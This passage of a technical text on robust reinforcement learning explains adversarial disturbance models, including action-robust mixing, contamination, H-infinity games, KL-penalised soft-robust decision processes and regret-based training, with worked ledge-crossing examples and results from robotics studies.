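The final stretch of training also affects which disturbances the policy can handle. Schott and colleagues took a trained HalfCheetah policy and trained it further against observation errors of a constant size. The resulting policies resisted errors of that size but handled much smaller or larger ones poorly. Training with randomly drawn sizes protected the policy over a wider range. A schedule that ends with a long period at full strength may therefore make the protagonist lose some of the skill it acquired in calmer conditions, unless training still includes weaker disturbances.

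## Mixing the adversary's influence with nominal dynamics

A designer can also leave the adversary at full strength and limit how often it acts. At each step, the adversary controls the outcome with probability α, and otherwise the dynamics are nominal. Because the adversary acts at random steps, it cannot save its disturbances for the most damaging moments, which it could do if the designer instead capped the number of disturbances.

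In the 20-step walk, an adversary with α = 0.05 acts at one step on average. If, whenever it acts, it raises the chance of a fall at that step from 0.02 to 0.1, the robot finishes 62% of its walks, compared with 12% when the adversary acts at every step.

### Replacing the protagonist's action

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) lets the adversary act through the robot's controls. In its probabilistic action-robust process, the protagonist chooses an action a and the adversary chooses an action b. The environment executes b with probability α and a otherwise. This represents abrupt interruptions, such as a sudden push.

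Let Q(s, a) be the worst-case return after the environment executes a in state s, with the same mixing at all later steps. The value of a state is then

V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of Q(s, a) + α min over b of Q(s, b).

The maximum and the minimum separate because the environment executes only one of the two actions. When it executes the adversary's action, the protagonist's choice makes no difference, so the protagonist can always pick the action with the highest Q. A deterministic optimal policy therefore always exists.

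The protagonist avoids states where one wrong action would be disastrous because Q includes the adversary's later turns. It does not try to counter the adversary within a step. On the ledge, the worst action is to step off the edge. If the crossing takes 20 steps and wrong steps on the detour do no harm, the detour becomes the better route once α exceeds about 0.8%.

### Blending the two actions

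In the other version that Tessler and colleagues studied, the environment executes a mixture of the two actions at every step:

(1 − α)a + αb.

This represents a constant interfering force, such as the extra weight of a robot heavier than its model. It limits the adversary's strength rather than how often it acts, much as a norm bound does.

The protagonist may have to randomise against a blended adversary. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a single-state problem in which actions are numbers between −1 and 1 and the reward is the square of the executed action. If α = 0.1 and the protagonist always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, the environment executes 0.8, and the reward is 0.64.

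Suppose instead that the protagonist tosses a coin to choose between 1 and −1, and the adversary must act without seeing the result. A push that weakens one of these actions strengthens the other. The expected reward is 0.81 + 0.01b², so the adversary's best choice is b = 0, and the protagonist gets 0.81. If the adversary replaced the action 10% of the time instead, the protagonist could play 1 every time and get an expected reward of 0.9.

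Some algorithms for continuous control search only for deterministic policies. One of them is DDPG, which Tessler and colleagues adapted for their experiments. Against a blended adversary, these algorithms can miss the best policy even if training goes perfectly.

### Results for different values of α

In 2019, Tessler and colleagues trained Hopper policies with α set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. They trained five policies for each combination of settings and ran each policy for 100 episodes with no adversary, on robots whose mass differed from any used in training.

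With the probabilistic adversary, performance peaked when α was between 0.1 and 0.15. The blended adversary often gave competitive results, but they showed no clear relation to α and could vary radically with slight changes to other settings.

The team then used α = 0.1 for both versions on other simulated robots. In most tasks, both did better than ordinary DDPG, whether or not random actions sometimes replaced the policy's. But on the inverted pendulum, where the policy has to balance a pole, training with the probabilistic adversary did worse than ordinary training. The team suggested that settings tuned on Hopper might not suit the pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for the protagonist to solve the task.

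Limiting how often the adversary acts can still allow impossible conditions. The chance that it acts at least three times in a row during 1,000 steps is nearly 60% at α = 0.1, but only about 0.1% at α = 0.01. If three wrong actions in a row are enough to tip the pole, no policy can prevent most of those falls.

The effect of α also depends on the length of a step. Hopper takes 125 steps per second, so at α = 0.1 the adversary takes control 12 or 13 times a second. Doubling the control rate without changing α doubles the number of interventions per second.

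Another experiment tested how much the adversary should train. In the main runs with the probabilistic adversary, the protagonist got ten updates for each one the adversary got. In theory, the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter for this adversary, so giving the adversary a larger share of the updates should lead to the same result, but performance fell. The protagonist may have had too few updates, or the stronger adversary may have pushed training towards a poor solution.

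The probabilistic adversary also helped the robot explore. When the team kept the robust objective but collected experience without the adversary, the policies lost the improvement. The same change made little difference to the blended version.

### Computing the best action adversary

The mixing probability is not the only way to soften an action adversary. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, mix two estimates of the return instead, and do not train an adversary at all. They let a disturbance δ of limited size change each action, and they train a critic to satisfy

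Q_adv(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[min over δ of Q_adv(s′, μ(s′) + δ)].

A short gradient search on the critic finds the most harmful δ, so the robot never has to act under attack during training. Repeating this update with exact calculation gives the policy's return against the strongest possible adversary, which neural networks can only estimate.

The policy then maximises ωQ + (1 − ω)Q_adv, where Q is an ordinary critic that assumes no disturbance. Nie and colleagues set ω between 0.4 and 0.6. Higher values worked better under weak disturbances, and lower values worked better under strong ones.

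Suppose the worst disturbance on the ledge always knocks the robot off. The weighted return for crossing is then 8ω − 20(1 − ω), which exceeds the detour's 4 only if ω is above 6/7. This threshold is the same as a 1/7 chance of a push, so here the weight 1 − ω acts like the probability that the adversary strikes during the crossing. At ω = 0.6, the robot would take the detour.

The 2025 experiments compared this method with TD3, an improved successor to DDPG, and with the two 2019 methods. Each cell gives the return without disturbance, then the return under the study's strongest attack. For the 2019 methods, the cells give the better score of the two versions.

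| Robot | TD3, no adversary | Probabilistic or blended adversary | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |

In Walker2d and Hopper, the 2019 methods earned somewhat less return than TD3 without disturbances but more under attack. In HalfCheetah and Ant, they did far worse than TD3 in both tests, so over-caution cannot be the whole explanation, and training probably failed on these robots. The original experiments used a weaker baseline, which may be one reason the 2019 results looked so much better.

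Some of the newer method's advantage may not come from worst-case reasoning either. In HalfCheetah, adding random noise to TD3's actions during training raised the undisturbed return to 11,167, most of the way to the newer method's 12,088. Under the strongest attack, the noise did not improve the HalfCheetah return, which was 2,902, but it raised the Ant return from 719 to 2,130.

The two critics' gradients can also conflict, in which case the method removes from each the part that opposes the other. Without this step, the undisturbed return in HalfCheetah fell to 10,458, and Hopper's return under the second-strongest attack fell from 2,554 to 1,025.

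### The contamination model

An adversary can also choose the next state directly. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, used a model from robust statistics called R-contamination. After action a in state s, the next state has the distribution

(1 − R)P₀(· | s, a) + Rq,

where P₀ is the nominal model, R is a number between 0 and 1, and q is any distribution over states. The adversary does the most harm by putting all of q on the state with the lowest value. This gives the backup, the equation that computes the value of an action from the values of later states:

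Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ[(1 − R)E₀[V(s′)] + R min over all s″ of V(s″)].

E₀ is the expectation under the nominal model, and V(s′) is the highest Q available in state s′. With probability R, the protagonist moves to the worst of all states.

Unlike a limit on KL divergence, contamination lets the adversary cause outcomes that the nominal model rules out. It gives the adversary slightly less power than a limit of R on total variation. On a ledge with a 5% nominal chance of a push, R = 0.1 lets the adversary raise the chance to 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%, while the same total variation radius allows 15%. The total variation set contains the contamination set, so its worst case is at least as bad, although Wang and Zou describe the total variation set as less conservative.

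This backup makes a learned adversary unnecessary. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of Q values and updates an entry after each observed transition. The robust version replaces the observed next state's value in that update with a mixture of that value and the lowest value in the table. In a simulated taxi task, Wang and Zou compared it with the alternating method of Pinto and colleagues, using an adversary that could choose the next state with probability R. Robust Q-learning earned more reward under worst-case transitions and varied less during training.

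### Robustness as a shorter horizon

In many tasks, contamination has the same effect as a lower discount factor. Suppose rewards are never negative and there is an absorbing failure state, which the robot can never leave and where it earns nothing. The failure state is worth 0, and no state can be worth less. The minimum in the backup is therefore 0, which leaves

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − R)E₀[V(s′)].

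This is the equation for ordinary planning with a discount factor of γ(1 − R). Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) derived this result in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* and extended it to tasks with safety constraints.

At γ = 0.99 and R = 0.05, the new discount factor is 0.9405. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor), falls from 100 steps to about 17, or from 0.8 seconds to 0.13 seconds at Hopper's control rate. A reward now loses half its weight in about 11 steps instead of 69.

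The policy becomes short-sighted because the adversary's jump to failure is equally likely in every state and after every action. The policy can't reduce this risk, so its best response is to collect rewards sooner.

This can make the protagonist more reckless. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. It can take a 20-step ledge, which it has a 60% chance of crossing, or a safe 60-step detour. If it falls, it enters the failure state.

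| | Ordinary planning, γ = 0.99 | Contamination, R = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Detour | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Choice | Detour | Ledge |

The ordinary policy takes the detour, while the robust policy takes the ledge and falls 40% of the time under nominal dynamics. The robust policy would take the ledge even if the chance of getting across were only 9%, because the assumed disasters make a 60-step trip very unlikely to succeed.

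Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found the same discounting in policy updates. A state t steps ahead gets a weight proportional to (γ(1 − R))ᵗ. The update also has a term for episodes that start in the worst state, which trains the policy to recover from it. If the worst state is absorbing, every action there has the same value, so this term is zero and the adversary's only effect is to shorten the horizon.

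The equivalence holds only if the failure state has value 0. If its value is −20, the backup at γ = 0.99 and R = 0.05 also subtracts about 1 point at every step, wherever the robot is. A long detour then accumulates a larger penalty than a short ledge, even before discounting.

A shorter horizon can still help when the model is wrong, because errors in predicted motion build up over time. Zhang and colleagues trained policies for a simulated racing car with discount factors of 0.95, 0.925 and 0.90, the lower two corresponding to R of about 0.026 and 0.053. They then changed the car's power, inertia, braking and steering. The policies with lower discount factors satisfied the limits on slow driving and driving near the edge in more of these conditions. Under some steering changes, they also earned more reward, even though the team scored every policy with the original 0.95.

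### Worst states that the robot cannot reach

Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, objected that contamination allows jumps no real disturbance could cause. A gust, for example, can push a drone only to a nearby position. They also pointed out that the minimum in the backup is the same for every state. In a grid with a cliff along one side, the backup therefore uses the same worst-case value for a robot far from the edge as for one beside it.

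Their alternative, adjacent contamination, limits the adversary to neighbouring states. The neighbours N(s) of a state s are all the states that the robot could reach from s in one step, with some action, under the nominal model. The backup becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ[(1 − R)E₀[V(s′)] + R min over s″ in N(s) of V(s″)].

In the example with the 60-step detour, this reverses the robust policy's reckless choice of the ledge, with R unchanged. The ledge is still worth 1.8, because a fall is possible from every point on it. On the detour, the adversary can at worst move the robot back one step, and this happens at 5% of steps. The detour is therefore worth about 5.1, so the robot takes it and avoids a real danger.

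Adjacent contamination also closely resembles the probabilistic action adversary. If actions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the current state, the two backups are identical when R = α, because choosing the worst neighbour is the same as choosing the worst action.

Hwang and Hong assume that transitions that are impossible in the simulator are probably impossible in reality too. This makes sense for a cliff that the robot could walk off by itself, but not for a rockfall that the designer left out of the simulator, because the state after the rockfall is not a neighbour of any other state. Ordinary contamination includes that state if it is on the designer's list of possible states, but treats the rockfall as equally likely everywhere.

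In a small problem, the learning algorithm can record which states have followed each state and take the minimum over that list. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has too many states for this, so Hwang and Hong train a second, pessimistic policy to minimize reward. At each step, this policy takes one action from the protagonist's current state, and the state it reaches stands in for the worst neighbour. If the pessimistic policy ran its own episodes instead, it would fail early and explore little of the environment.

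### How much data these methods need

Protection against occasional adversarial actions requires almost no more data than ordinary learning, at least in small problems. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, studied the probabilistic adversary with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. To get within a small error ε of the best worst-case return, their algorithm needs a number of episodes of order

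SAH³/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than this order even without an adversary. General methods for zero-sum games need more episodes by a factor of A or H², which for 20-step episodes means up to 400 times as many.

The algorithm keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every value. The protagonist follows the optimistic estimates, and the simulated adversary follows the pessimistic ones. With high probability, the gap between the two estimates limits how far the current policy can be from the best one, so the designer can stop training once the gap is small enough.

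Wang and Zou proved in 2021 that robust Q-learning under contamination needs at most a constant factor more samples than the known bound for ordinary Q-learning. Hwang and Hong proved a bound of the same order for adjacent contamination, provided each state's recorded neighbours include the worst one. This condition is hardest to meet when the worst neighbour is a rare accident, because the learner may have to visit a state many times before the accident occurs.

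Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of updates that robust Q-learning needs. Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to predict robust Q-values from a description of a maze. Starting from these predictions reduced the initial error and made robust Q-learning converge faster across several maze sizes and contamination levels.

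## Charging the adversary for departing from the nominal model

A hard limit doesn't penalize disturbances within it, so the adversary tends to use everything the limit permits. A designer can instead allow any disturbance and subtract from the adversary's reward a penalty that grows with the size of the disturbance. The adversary then disturbs the system only where the damage exceeds the penalty. The designer has to choose how heavily to penalize disturbances instead of setting a maximum size.

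### H-infinity control

H-infinity control puts a price on disturbances in this way. Let z stand for everything the controller should keep small, such as position error and control effort, and let w be the disturbance. The H-infinity norm of the controlled system is the largest possible ratio of ‖z‖ to ‖w‖ when the system starts at rest. Each norm here is the square root of the sum of squares over the whole episode. Keeping the ratio at or below √g is the same as keeping

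Σ (‖zₜ‖² − g‖wₜ‖²) ≤ 0

for every possible disturbance. In the corresponding game, the controller minimises this sum and the adversary maximises it, paying g for each unit of squared disturbance.

A controller that satisfies this condition at a low g also tolerates larger errors in the model. Morimoto and Doya explain why in their 2000 conference paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning*. A modelling error acts like a disturbance produced by the system's own motion. By the small gain theorem, the system stays stable as long as the error's gain from z to w is below 1/√g.

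### A game with one number

Suppose a single number x measures how far a machine is from its target. The controller adds a correction u and the adversary adds a push w, so the next value is x + u + w. The controller minimises, and the adversary maximises,

Σ (x² + u² − g·w²).

Suppose the worst-case total from x is Px² for some number P. Once the controller has moved the machine to y = x + u, the adversary picks w to maximise P(y + w)² − gw². If g is larger than P, the best push is w = Py/(g − P). If g is smaller than P, the damage grows faster than the charge, and the adversary gains by pushing ever harder. Solving for the controller's best correction gives

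P = ½(1 + √(1 + 4g/(g − 1))) and u = −kx, where k = P − 1.

The feedback gain k is the share of the error that the controller tries to remove in one step. The nominal cost in the table is the sum of x² + u² with no pushes, per unit of squared initial state. The last column gives the penalty below which an adversary could increase the cost without limit against that controller.

| Price g in the game | Gain k | Nominal cost | Controller's breaking price |
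|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.62 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 1.625 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| 2.5 | 0.884 | 1.81 | 2.28 |
| Approaching 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A constant push is enough to find how large the penalty weight g must be to deter the adversary. If the adversary applies the same w at every step, the machine settles at x = w/k, where the correction exactly cancels the push. The cost per step is then (1 + 1/k²)w², which exceeds the adversary's penalty of gw² if g is below 1 + 1/k². Raising k to 1 lowers this threshold to 2. A higher gain overshoots the target, which the adversary can exploit by pushing in alternating directions.

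If the penalty weight on the adversary is below 2, the adversary can force unlimited cost on any controller, so the game gives no reason to prefer one controller over another. As a designer lowers the weight to get more robustness, the cost rises gradually from 1.618 to 2, but once the weight falls below 2 the problem has no solution.

The robust controller is also more forceful than the ordinary one. At k = 1, it tries to remove the whole error at once. Without disturbances, its squared corrections add up to 1 per unit of squared initial state, compared with 0.447 for the ordinary controller. Its over-conservatism takes the form of wasted effort rather than hesitation. *HAC-LOCO* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) similarly observes that methods for legged robots which put robustness first often produce stiff, high-frequency movements that waste energy. Where strong actions are dangerous, as on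 a ledge, the same objective can favour restraint.

The extra force can be worthwhile when the model is wrong. Suppose the machine drifts and its motor is weak, so that the next value is really 1.5x + 0.6u. The error then grows by about 13% per step with the ordinary controller but shrinks by 10% per step with k = 1.

### The pendulum experiments

Morimoto and Doya turned this game into a learning method. They trained one network to control the system and another to disturb it. At each step, they added g·w² to the controller's reward as a bonus for withstanding the disturbance w. They noted that no suitable policy exists if g is too small.

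In a linear test, where the task was to keep a pendulum balanced near upright, both learned policies came close to the exact solution from H-infinity theory. Training started from a controller that could already balance the pendulum. A harder test was swinging up a hanging pendulum with a mass of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01. The robust controller still succeeded when the mass was raised to 3 kilograms and the friction coefficient to 0.3, while the ordinary controller failed. On the original pendulum, however, the ordinary controller needed fewer swings.

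The penalty coefficient on the adversary's squared force was 4 in the linear test and about 0.05 in the swing-up test. It converts squared force into units of reward, so the designer has to adjust it after rescaling either the force or the reward.

### A price on changing probabilities

The adversary can also pay for changing the probabilities of events. Suppose it may replace the nominal model P with any model Q, but pays 1/β for each unit of KL divergence between them. For a policy with return R, the result is

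min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/β)KL(Q‖P) } = −(1/β) ln E_P[e^(−βR)].

The right-hand side contains no adversary. It is the entropic risk measure with risk parameter β, written here so that higher values are better. To derive the identity, let Q* be the model that multiplies the nominal probability of each outcome by e^(−βR) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For any Q, the expression inside the braces equals the right-hand side plus (1/β)KL(Q‖Q*). This extra term is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*. Maximising the entropic measure under nominal dynamics is therefore the same as training against an adversary penalised for KL divergence.

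On the ledge, with a nominal push probability of 0.05, the measure equals

8 − (1/β) ln(0.95 + 0.05e^(28β)).

| Risk parameter β | Price 1/β | Adversary's chance of a push | Value of the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 5% | 6.6 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 8% | 6.2 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 18% | 5.2 |
| 0.0735 | 13.6 | 29% | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 46% | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 93% | −5.4 |

The detour is always worth 4, so it becomes the better route once β exceeds about 0.0735. For small β, the measure is roughly the average return minus β/2 times the variance. At 0.0735, that approximation still gives the ledge a value of 5.2, because variance alone does not capture how much worse the rare fall is than a typical crossing.

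For linear systems, the KL penalty gives the H-infinity game again. Moving the mean of Gaussian noise with variance σ² by w produces a KL divergence of w²/(2σ²), so the penalty is again proportional to the squared disturbance. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal Stochastic Linear Systems with Exponential Performance Criteria and Their Relation to Deterministic Differential Games*, showed that a controller minimising the expected exponential of a quadratic cost uses the same feedback as one playing such a game. In the one-number example with σ² = 1, the coefficient on w² is g = 1/(2β). The breaking point at g = 2 therefore corresponds to β = 0.25, above which the expected exponential cost grows without limit.

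*Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) brought the penalty into economics to describe decision makers who do not fully trust their own model. A more recent paper, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), covers robust Markov decision processes alongside ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities.

### Soft-robust decision processes

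Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, extended the penalty to decisions over many steps. In their soft-robust process, the adversary may choose any transition probabilities at each step and pays a penalty D for departing from the nominal ones. A hard budget is a special case, in which D is zero inside the uncertainty set and infinite outside it. With a KL penalty, the value of a state satisfies

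V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (γ/β) ln E₀[e^(−βV(s′))] },

where E₀ is the expectation under the nominal model. Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this equivalence. Every convex risk measure, a class that includes the entropic one, corresponds to some penalty, and the soft-robust and risk-sensitive problems then have the same values and the same optimal policies. One of these policies is always deterministic and depends only on the current state.

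They also proved that the value equation has exactly one solution for every β, so the problem never breaks down as it can in the one-number game. This is because they assume rewards between 0 and 1, which keeps the possible damage finite. As β grows, the protagonist approaches worst-path planning, as it does under a large KL radius.

The penalty avoids some of the compounding that makes per-step budgets pessimistic. KL divergences add up over time, so without discounting, the total penalty for a given change in the chance of a fall is the same whether the designer models the crossing as one step or twenty. In both cases, the robot switches to the detour at β = 0.0735. A hard KL limit, by contrast, is much looser if it applies to each step than if the same radius applies to the whole crossing.

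### Prices compared with budgets

For any single policy, a price can reproduce a hard budget. If the budget limits the KL divergence to δ, Lagrangian duality gives

worst-case return = max over λ ≥ 0 of { min over Q of (E_Q[R] + λKL(Q‖P)) − λδ }.

The λ that achieves the maximum is the penalty weight that matches the budget δ. Subtracting λδ from the worst-case result under this penalty gives the worst-case result under the budget.

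The penalty coefficient that matches a given hard budget depends on the policy. Under the hard budget, the robot switches routes at δ = 0.06, where the matching coefficient for the ledge is about 24. The matching coefficient for the detour is zero, because pushes do no harm there. If the designer uses a coefficient of 24 for both routes, the ledge is worth 5.5 and the robot takes it.

The robot switches only at a price of 13.6, when the adversary chooses a 29% chance of a push. At that probability, the ledge's expected return is about −0.2. The objective still values it at 4 because it adds the adversary's payment of 4.2. The soft value is therefore not a return that the robot can count on. It does give a different kind of guarantee, which covers every model Q:

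E_Q[R] ≥ soft value − (1/β)KL(Q‖P).

At β = 0.05, for example, the soft value of the ledge is 5.2. If the true chance of a push is 10% instead of 5%, the return is guaranteed to be at least 4.7 and is actually 5.2. This guarantee weakens gradually as the true model moves away from the nominal one, whereas a hard budget gives no guarantee once the true model lies outside the uncertainty set.

Training with a penalty can also select a compromise that no hard budget would. Suppose a third path returns 5.9 without a push and −8.1 with one. For every chance of a push, either the ledge or the detour has a higher expected return, so a policy trained under a hard budget never takes this path. Under the penalty with β = 0.0735, however, the third path is worth 4.7, while the other two are worth 4. Any policy that is best under some KL budget is still best under the penalty for some value of β.

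In a game with many steps, a fixed penalty weight corresponds to a different total budget for each starting state. In the one-number game at g = 4, the adversary's best push is 0.19x, so it pushes hard only when the machine is far from its target. Its squared pushes over the episode add up to 0.044 starting from x = 1 and 4.4 starting from x = 10. With a fixed total budget, the protagonist would also have to keep track of how much the adversary had left, which is unnecessary with a penalty because the total the adversary has already used doesn't affect its next push.

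Penalties suit disturbances that have no natural maximum. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) argues that Gaussian noise, which is common in science and engineering, is hard to represent with a norm limit. Such noise can take any value, though larger values are less likely, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

A penalty for departing from the nominal model can also delay the point at which the robot gives up. Suppose a rockfall closes the detour in 1% of episodes under the nominal model. At β = 0.0735, the adversary raises this only to about 2%, because the robot loses 10 points to a rockfall, compared with 28 to a push on the ledge. The robot keeps taking the detour until β reaches about 0.76, ten times the value at which it left the ledge, and then stays put. Between those values, the penalty produces the behaviour a designer would probably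 want. But the penalty depends on how improbable a condition is, not on whether the robot could overcome it. If rockfalls were common in the nominal model, the adversary could cause them with little penalty.

Soft penalties can also make a policy too conservative. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) studies policies learned from a fixed set of recorded data. Many methods for learning such policies subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the data leave the model uncertain, which is a form of soft robustness. In one example, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. In the data, the first option gives a reward half the time, and the second never appears. With a large enough penalty, the agent always picks the first option, even if the second would give a reward every time.

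An agent trained without the penalty, on a range of plausible models, briefly tried the second option and then settled on whichever was better. It earned slightly less than the cautious agent when the second option was worse, and clearly more when the second option was better. This works only when trying the second option loses little reward.

### The dissipation constraint

Learned controllers rarely have an exact value function, so researchers have turned the H-infinity condition into a constraint that neural networks can approximate. In *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Tian and colleagues (2019) trained a controller together with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from rest and should fall over time. Their simulated cart kept its pole balanced after sudden pushes four to six times as strong as its own maximum force, while the other methods almost always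 failed. The approach is harder to use for a robot that has to keep moving, because the Lyapunov function favours a return to rest.

Zhai and colleagues kept the ordinary reward in 2022 and added a dissipation inequality as a constraint on both players:

E[F(s′)] − F(s) ≤ ½(λ²‖w‖ − ‖r‖).

F acts like stored energy, and the inequality limits how much of it a disturbance of a given size can add. The constant λ sets the permitted amplification. During training, each player loses reward in proportion to how far the left side exceeds the right. This penalty encourages the protagonist to take stabilising actions and discourages the adversary from applying disturbances that do too much harm for their size.

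This constraint is not quite the penalty in the H-infinity game, because a larger push raises the right-hand side and gives the adversary more room. The theory also requires F to be non-negative and to lie between two multiples of the reward, but in the experiments F was trained to predict the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than average and is often negative. The inequality was therefore a useful training signal, but it did not guarantee that the finished policy was stable.

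Zhai and colleagues tested robustness on 100 combinations of masses for two body parts. The table gives the number of combinations in which a policy failed in fewer than 2% of episodes, averaged over seven training runs. The domain randomisation policies were trained directly on the test masses.

| Training method | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 59 | 36 | 67 | 15 |
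| RARL | 73 | 41 | 83 | 20 |
| Domain randomisation | 78 | 33 | 84 | 22 |
| Dissipation constraint | 77 | 44 | 87 | 38 |

The constraint gave the best result in three of the four tasks, with the largest lead in Hopper. But an episode counted as a success if it lasted long enough, regardless of its return. A policy could score well by staying upright without making much progress, so the constrained policies may still be over-conservative.

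A second experiment raised the adversary's maximum force. On both pendulums, RARL's performance fell sharply beyond a certain force, while the constrained method tolerated stronger adversaries. In HalfCheetah, the force made little difference to either method, and in Hopper, both methods' results fluctuated widely.

In a simulated quadcopter with 10% random noise on its motors, the constrained controller overshot less on the pitch and roll axes than a controller trained without an adversary, and it used smaller control signals. The team also flew a real quadcopter through racing gates with payloads of up to 99 grams. Compared with a standard feedback controller, the constrained controller had 39% less error in pitch and 63% less in roll, but 40% more in yaw. The team did not fly a policy trained with RARL, so the flights do not show how much the constraint contributed.

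### H-infinity training for legged robots

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, trained a four-legged robot against a network that chose a force on its trunk from the robot's current state. The cost C of a step is the gap between the highest possible task reward and the reward the robot gets. The adversary receives C − η‖d‖, where d is the force and η is the price. The protagonist maximises its usual reward, subject to the constraint

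η‖d‖ − C + V(s) − V(s′) > 0 on average,

where V predicts future cost. This has the same form as the dissipation inequality, with V in place of F. It allows a high cost for a moment if the robot is moving into a better state. If the inequality holds at every step, the V terms cancel when added up, except for the first and last. The total cost is then at most η times the total force, plus the cost predicted at the start.

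The adversary's penalty per unit of force, η, changes during training. After each batch of experience, the new η is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the latest ratio of total cost to total force. This ratio falls as the robot learns to resist pushes, so the adversary can then push harder for the same penalty. The rule therefore works like a schedule tied to the policy's current robustness, and does not enforce a level of robustness chosen in advance.

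The team also kept a hard cap of 100 newtons. They compared the full method with three alternatives: a learned adversary without the constraint, random forces with the constraint, and random forces alone. In both random versions, the maximum force rose gradually to 100 newtons.

The policy trained with a learned adversary but no constraint failed immediately on all three terrain types, even under random forces, so the cap alone did not make adversarial training work. The full method followed speed commands at least as well as the policy trained only on random forces, even though the test also used random forces. It also recovered better from sudden 150-newton pushes, especially on stairs and uneven ground.

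In the hardest test, the team trained a new adversary against each finished policy. The policy trained with the full method withstood many attacks, while the others fell at the first. That policy had an advantage, because the new adversaries used the same training procedure as the adversary it had trained against. Real robots trained with the method also stayed up when people kicked them or pulled on their legs, and one kept its balance on its hind legs when heavy objects struck it.

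### Letting the ratio set the price

Work since then has tried to avoid choosing a price by hand. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, trained a drone controller on the H-infinity game. In 2026, Lee and Lee replaced the subtraction with a fraction:

(expected total cost) / (expected total squared disturbance).

Call the numerator J₁ and the denominator J₂. When the adversary improves its policy by small steps, it moves in the direction of ∇J₁ − (J₁/J₂)∇J₂. This is the direction it would take in a game with a penalty weight of J₁/J₂, so the current ratio acts as the penalty weight and adjusts automatically as both players learn.

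The team compared the fractional method with RARL and others on two simulated robot arms, with ten training runs each. On the simpler arm, which only had to reach a target, the fractional method and RARL both kept costs low under random forces. On the harder task of pushing an object, the fractional method had the lowest average cost and varied least between runs. It also kept costs low when the team changed the joints' damping and motor strength.

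Some tasks, such as reaching for a distant target, have a positive cost even without disturbances. In these tasks, the adversary can make the ratio of cost to disturbance size arbitrarily large by shrinking its pushes towards zero, because the cost stays positive. An ideal adversary would therefore barely push, and the protagonist would learn little robustness from it. Classical H-infinity control avoids this problem by measuring the ratio from rest, where zero disturbance means zero cost.

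Another approach gives the policy information about the disturbance. In 2026, *ADAPT* gave its humanoid's policy an estimate of the outside force. The policy was trained with forces of at most 40 newtons and tested with pulls on the torso of up to 60. It followed speed commands better than a baseline policy, and the real robot leaned its whole body against the force. A policy that can detect a push does not have to brace all the time, so this approach may reduce the need for caution whatever the adversary's limit.

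## Rewarding the adversary only for difficulty that can be overcome

Instead of penalising improbable disturbances, a designer can reward the adversary for a low return only if another policy could have achieved a higher one. The adversary then gains little or nothing by blocking the only route to the goal.

Objectives of this kind all need an estimate of the best achievable return,

V*(ν) = max over μ′ of J(μ′, ν),

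where ν is whatever the adversary has chosen, such as a pattern of pushes or the layout of a maze.

### Regret

The regret of a protagonist μ is the return it could have earned but did not:

regret(μ, ν) = V*(ν) − J(μ, ν).

Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the lowest maximum regret. In a maze with a walled-off goal, the optimal return V* and the protagonist's return are both 0, so regret is 0 and an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by building such a maze.

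Dennis and colleagues turned this into a training method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). They estimate V* with a third learner, the antagonist, which performs the same task as the protagonist but shares the adversary's objective. Training repeats four steps:

1. Let the adversary choose an environment.
2. Run several episodes in it with the protagonist and several with the antagonist.
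3. Estimate the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Update the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

The protagonist and the antagonist can also train on the ordinary reward instead of regret, because neither can affect the other's return. In the experiments, this worked better for learning to solve complex mazes, probably because the regret estimate is noisy.

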